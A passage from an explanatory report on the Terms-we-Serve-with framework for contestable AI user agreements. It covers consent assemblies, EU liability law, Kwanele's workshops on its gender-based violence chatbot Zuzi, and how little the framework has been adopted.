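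*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) would instead take most of the decisions away from individual users. It proposes consent assemblies, in which randomly selected people hear from companies, regulators and campaigners, then decide on everyone's behalf whether a use of data is acceptable. An assembly could refuse the use or set conditions on it. Each assembly would consider one purpose, such as training generative AI, so there would be no need for a separate assembly for every company.

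This deals with the reading problem better than TwSw does. A small group would have the time and help to understand a document that millions of people would otherwise skip. Existing citizens' panels range from about 15 people meeting for a day or two to about 100 people deliberating over some 20 days. Random selection would also make it harder for a company to choose agreeable participants, although it gives marginalised groups only their proportional share of seats. Kyi and colleagues suggest that such groups might sometimes need to make their own collective decisions.

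Consent assemblies are as untested as most of TwSw. Kyi and colleagues worked through two imagined cases and asked an outside expert to review them, but did not run an assembly. They note that governments do not always have to follow the recommendations of existing citizens' assemblies. The proposal concerns permission to use data, so it would not give the tenant a way to recover her money.

### European law

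When Rakova introduced the framework on Mozilla's website, European law seemed like it might help with this. Rakova and colleagues cited the European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive as a sign that regulators were taking contestability seriously, and hoped TwSw would help companies respond to it. According to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal's progress, *AI liability directive*, the September 2022 draft would have created a "presumption of causality" that companies could rebut. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage. Those measures address the burden of proof, which Rakova's clauses leave with the user.

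The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. According to *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), a notice from the European Association of Private International Law, the official reason was that no agreement was foreseeable. The Commission left open whether it would try again with a revised proposal or a different approach.

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes duties that resemble the complaint and mediation parts of TwSw, but for a narrower set of disputes. Articles 20 and 21 require online platforms, except most small ones, to handle complaints about content moderation, such as removing a post or suspending an account. Users can also take these disputes to a certified outside body, though it cannot impose a binding settlement. A chatbot's mistake about a legal deadline is not a moderation decision, so the tenant could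 not use this route. Before certifying an outside body, national regulators must check that it is independent and has the necessary expertise. A similar requirement would be a sensible way to fill the blank in Rakova's clause.

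## Where has it been tried, and who has taken it up?

Rakova and her coauthors have tried TwSw on one real product, a chatbot for people reporting gender-based violence in South Africa. A 2022 workshop with Kwanele, the nonprofit planning the chatbot, led to recommendations but no finished user agreement. Kwanele, now called Gender Rights in Tech (GRIT), has since released the chatbot, Zuzi. No company, regulator or standards body appears to have adopted TwSw as a whole.

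### The Kwanele workshop

Kwanele's founder, Leonora Tima, wanted a chatbot because people could not find legal information they understood. In Mozilla's *Making trustworthy chatbots to support women plagued by violence and abuse*, she describes high-school students who relied on Facebook to learn about the legal system, and people who posted there and then faced defamation cases. Kwanele first tried a system that needed its staff to enter much of the information, but found it too limited and turned to large language models.

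Rakova and colleagues report that Kwanele planned three roles for the chatbot:

- a legal analyst, to put government regulations into plain language
- a crisis social worker, to guide people through reporting violence and finding help
- a mental health therapist, to talk with victims in a vulnerable state

A lawyer, a social worker and a therapist owe their clients different duties, so a single agreement covering all three roles would be hard to write even if humans provided the service. Data was another reasonable concern. Rakova cites research that criticised the builders of earlier reporting apps for extracting users' data, sometimes without being open about it.

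The workshop took place online, and the Mozilla Foundation (2022) counted it among its fellows' highlights of the year. Rakova and colleagues recruited 15 experts in AI transparency and accountability through Mozilla's Trustworthy AI Working Group. The experts included Kwanele staff, academics, policymakers and people from civil society. They split into five groups, one for each dimension of the framework, and each group talked for an hour with a moderator who took notes. The participants used design fiction, in which people work through an imagined product to find problems before anyone builds the real one.

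Rakova described the discussions in her blog series for the Mozilla Foundation:

| Group | What it discussed |
|---|---|
| Co-constitution | How to involve people throughout the chatbot's life, from design to audits |
| Friction | Self-care reminders, and warnings about who would receive a user's data |
| Refusal (then "veto power") | How user feedback would change the system, bias in language models, and what data the police would get |
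| Complaint | Why complaints fail to reach the people who build a product, and how a chatbot that misunderstands users can alienate them |
| Disclosure-centered mediation | What to disclose and to whom, such as telling users that the chatbot is automated and offering a connection to local social workers |

Rakova and colleagues then drew five recommendations from the notes:

- communicate better in user agreements, with scenarios that fit the person's situation instead of a single yes or no
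- give people clear ways to escalate a harm, sensitive to the needs of different communities
- handle complaints through a set process, in which staff confirm, recognise and acknowledge the problem and then follow up
- design a compassionate interface that promotes transparency and self-care
- improve the flow of information between product teams and the frontline workers who deal with reports of harm

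Three of the five recommendations concern what happens after someone reports a harm, where standard terms usually offer very little. If the chatbot gave a woman the wrong steps for getting a protection order and she lost a week, these recommendations would let her reach a person who would acknowledge the mistake, get back to her, and tell the developers.

But getting back to her requires a way to contact her, and a message about her complaint could put her in danger if the man she is reporting checks her phone. GRIT now advertises anonymous chats, which avoid that risk but make it harder to tell a user that an earlier answer was wrong. One solution would be to give her a code she could use to look up the outcome herself.

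None of the recommendations specifies what the police would receive. This is a serious omission because Tima's team asked more than 800 people about violence and technology and found them wary of going to the police, according to the BBC's *I built this 'AI aunt' for women after family tragedy*. A short clause could say, for instance, that the nonprofit gives the police nothing unless the user requests it or a court orders it. That would probably matter more to many users than a kinder interface.

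### Limits of the trial

The workshop is weak evidence that the framework works. Rakova and colleagues chose the participants for their expertise, which is reasonable for a design exercise but reveals little about what users want. The framework tells companies to put the most affected people first, but Rakova and colleagues do not list survivors of violence among the participants, although some of the experts may have been survivors.

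The workshop also had no comparison group. Fifteen similar experts with a few hours and no framework might well have recommended a complaints process too. Because the organisers assigned a group to each dimension, every dimension was bound to be discussed, so the workshop could hardly have shown that one was unnecessary.

Rakova and colleagues write that Kwanele has "taken steps" towards putting the ideas into practice, but don't describe them. There is no public sign that Kwanele rewrote its terms of service. In the current App Store description, GRIT clearly labels Zuzi as an AI chatbot and promises that conversations stay "completely confidential", but does not warn that the chatbot's legal guidance might be wrong. GRIT advertises a tool for reporting officials who abuse their power, but mentions none for reporting the chatbot's mistakes. The description is an advertisement, though, and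 the app itself may include such a warning or tool.

Mozilla was involved in nearly every part of the trial. It paid Rakova and ran the working group that supplied the participants. Kwanele was a project in that group, according to the programme for Mozilla's annual festival, MozFest (2023). It also won a prize in Mozilla's 2023 Responsible AI Challenge for startups, and Mozilla gave it financial and technical support for its app. Tima called Mozilla "the catalyst in my AI journey".

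None of this is improper, and a small nonprofit probably could not have done the work without help. But a nonprofit that shares its funder's values is about the easiest partner TwSw could have. A company with investors and a legal department would be a much harder test, and Rakova and colleagues have not reported working with one.

### Testing Zuzi

Rakova later led two more online workshops with Kwanele, each two hours long, to evaluate a working version of Zuzi. Researchers from Data & Society and the University of Texas at Austin helped design them. They tested the chatbot, not the framework, although Rakova notes in her account for the Mozilla Foundation that Kwanele had used TwSw earlier in Zuzi's design.

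In the first session, small groups created five scenarios about a fictional person, K, who wants to understand her legal rights and find support. They imagined what K would ask and which answers would help her most. Something unexpected then happened in each story, and the groups discussed what could go wrong and what should have happened instead. In the second session, participants invented their own characters, tried the scenarios on Zuzi, and suggested ways to fix the problems they found.

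They raised several problems:

- Zuzi's answers to more specific legal questions could be inaccurate.
- Its answers were inconsistent when users rephrased a question.
- It would need to cope with slang, sentence fragments and misspellings in languages other than English.
- A lost connection could force users to tell their story again, which might retraumatize them.
- Users might expect emotional support that a chatbot could not provide.

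The last problem casts doubt on the therapist role that Kwanele had planned in 2022. The inconsistency is easier to test for, because testers can ask the same question in ten ways and count the conflicting answers without a lawyer. But matching answers can all be wrong, so someone who knows South African law also has to check them.

Some of these faults may be outside Kwanele's control. According to *Kwanele Chat Bot*, a grant description from the research funding programme Grand Challenges, Kwanele planned to build on OpenAI's GPT-4. If an outside company supplies the model, Kwanele can promise its users a good complaints process but cannot promise that the supplier will fix the model. The users would have no agreement with the supplier, like students whose university buys exam-proctoring software. A TwSw agreement with Kwanele would therefore need matching promises in Kwanele's contract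 with the supplier.

Rakova does not report how many people took part, how many questions they asked or how often Zuzi was wrong. Her aim was to find out what the technical team should measure after release, and the workshops seem well suited to that. She argues that developers must test even a general-purpose model in the setting where people will use it, because a question about discrimination, for example, means something different in medical diagnosis than in content moderation.

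Rakova describes the participants in the second session as "community members" and does not say whether any were survivors. Tima called the workshops the first in an ongoing process of testing.

### Zuzi since 2024

Julius (2024) reported in *GRIT introduces AI chatbot to UCT staff and students* that by July 2024 Kwanele had become GRIT and was asking staff and students at the University of Cape Town to try the chatbot. In September, TimesLIVE (2024) reported that the app had almost 10,000 downloads and that Zuzi would launch soon.

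The launch took longer than that. Nukta reported that about 15 women met in late January 2025 to discuss the latest version of the app. One of them, a 35-year-old sex worker who asked to be called Peaches, said police had violated her. GRIT also ran a workshop on Zuzi with sex workers, according to *SA*, an article from Gender Links, a Southern African women's rights organisation.

Paris Peace Forum's *Zuzi AI* (2025) describes Zuzi as already available on WhatsApp, Facebook and the web. In November 2025, the BBC reported that the chatbot would join GRIT's app that month, so it probably reached messaging services first. The app then had 13,000 users and had received about 10,000 requests for help in September, but those figures don't measure how well Zuzi answers questions. Lisa Vetten, a South African specialist in gender-based violence, told the BBC she worries about chatbots giving women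 "very confident answers" to legal problems.

Men had also used Zuzi during testing. Some were victims, while others were perpetrators who wanted help with their anger. This makes any user agreement difficult to write, because a man might tell Zuzi that he is about to hurt his partner. A promise of complete confidentiality would protect him but endanger her, whereas a promise to report threats might deter men from asking for help. The people who should help draft the agreement would therefore include some whose interests directly conflict.

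GRIT is now extending Zuzi to cover abortion. In *Bots and Barriers* (2026), Ronel Koekemoer, GRIT's head of safeguarding, who helped facilitate the earlier Zuzi workshops, describes visiting clinics with no signs on the door and finding that the information online was outdated. Abortion on request is legal in South Africa up to 13 weeks, but users ask Zuzi whether it is legal and how to respond when a clinic refuses them. GRIT is therefore collecting local information for the chatbot. Koekemoer calls tools like Zuzi a stopgap that cannot replace human care.

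She also writes that GRIT is creating the chatbot with sex workers, rural communities, young people in poorly served schools, and Deaf people who respond to gender-based violence. This participation is far broader than the 2022 workshop's and is close to TwSw's idea of co-constitution. But these groups are shaping the product, and neither Koekemoer nor Tima describes them as writing its terms. TwSw may have encouraged this approach, though Tima says her team had done a lot of work in the community before turning to AI.

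### Publications and adopters

Rakova, Shelby and Ma presented the framework in 2023 at EAAMO, an academic conference on algorithms and social equity. The journal *Big Data & Society* published their article online on 15 November that year. By March 2026, Crossref, a registry of academic publications, had recorded 11 citations of the article. That is a modest number after more than two years, and it includes any work that mentions TwSw only in passing. Papers that apply the framework by name seem to come only from its own authors.

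Other researchers have approached the same problem with their own theories. *Data Agency Theory* (Ajmani, Stapleton and colleagues, 2024) starts with Crisis Text Line, an American suicide hotline that used people's conversations to train a customer-service chatbot for a for-profit spin-off. The hotline defended itself by pointing to the long terms of service its users had accepted. The case is a good example for Kwanele of what careless terms could allow.

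Ajmani and colleagues argue that consent policies determine how much control a group has over its data, because nobody can negotiate them individually. Drawing on the philosopher Iris Young, they judge a policy by whether it reduces the group's oppression, and apply this test to Reddit's terms of service and American research ethics procedures. Their theory concerns people who supply data, while TwSw also covers people harmed by a system's output, such as the woman who received the wrong advice about a protection order.

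In a review of 2023, the Mozilla Foundation wrote that its senior fellows had made "an indelible mark on the AI landscape". It reported that Rakova was promoting TwSw by mentoring startups that worked on ChatGPT-like models for gender equity and healthcare, and that she had led a workshop called "Prototyping Social Norms and Agreements in Responsible AI" at the Responsible AI Challenge. Mozilla did not name the startups or report that any of them had changed their terms. It also described Rakova's work as aiming to improve training data through better user agreements, although the framework is mainly about harm and redress.

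Mentoring young companies is a sensible way to spread the idea, since they have few users and no settled contract to defend. But neither Mozilla nor Rakova and her coauthors name a company with a completed TwSw agreement, or a regulator or standard that has adopted the framework. Apryl Williams, Rakova's colleague in the Mozilla cohort, seems to have got further with policymakers. In June 2022, she presented algorithmic reparation, which TwSw applies to contracts, to a US government committee. In September, she discussed it at a workshop that included product teams from Meta and Microsoft. Mozilla's review of that year mentions no similar meetings about TwSw.

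### Rakova's later work

While still at Mozilla, Rakova turned from contracts to the broader use of friction in design. In *Speculative F(r)iction in Generative AI*, she invites people to contribute to a "living archive" of design fiction about AI. She hopes that well-placed friction will help people understand algorithms better and give them more choice over how algorithms affect their lives. The Mozilla Foundation, in its announcement of an online launch event for the project, suggested treating user agreements as design fiction, so that builders could use them to anticipate and repair the harms of language models.

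A company can imagine a user agreement without signing anything, which makes the agreement much easier to adopt. An imagined agreement may reveal a problem before launch, but it doesn't serve most of the purpose of a contract, because users cannot rely on it afterwards.

A newsletter called Speculative Friction explores the same theme through interviews and invites readers to write short stories. In one piece, *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, law professor Brett Frischmann compares friction in software to speed bumps, which cities put on some residential streets but not on highways, and which people don't want every five yards. Frischmann also proposes testing whether people understand what they consent to. GRIT's app is a good example of useful friction, because a user must hold the panic button for five seconds to summon an armed response. This presumably prevents some accidental calls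 without delaying help for long.

Frischmann is much less comfortable with software that seems to care. He argues that people should be scared when an AI system mimics empathy, because someone designed it to do so for a purpose they may not share. Zuzi has the persona of a warm, trustworthy aunt. GRIT asked people in the communities it serves whether the chatbot should sound like a lawyer, a social worker or someone else, and they wanted an aunt.
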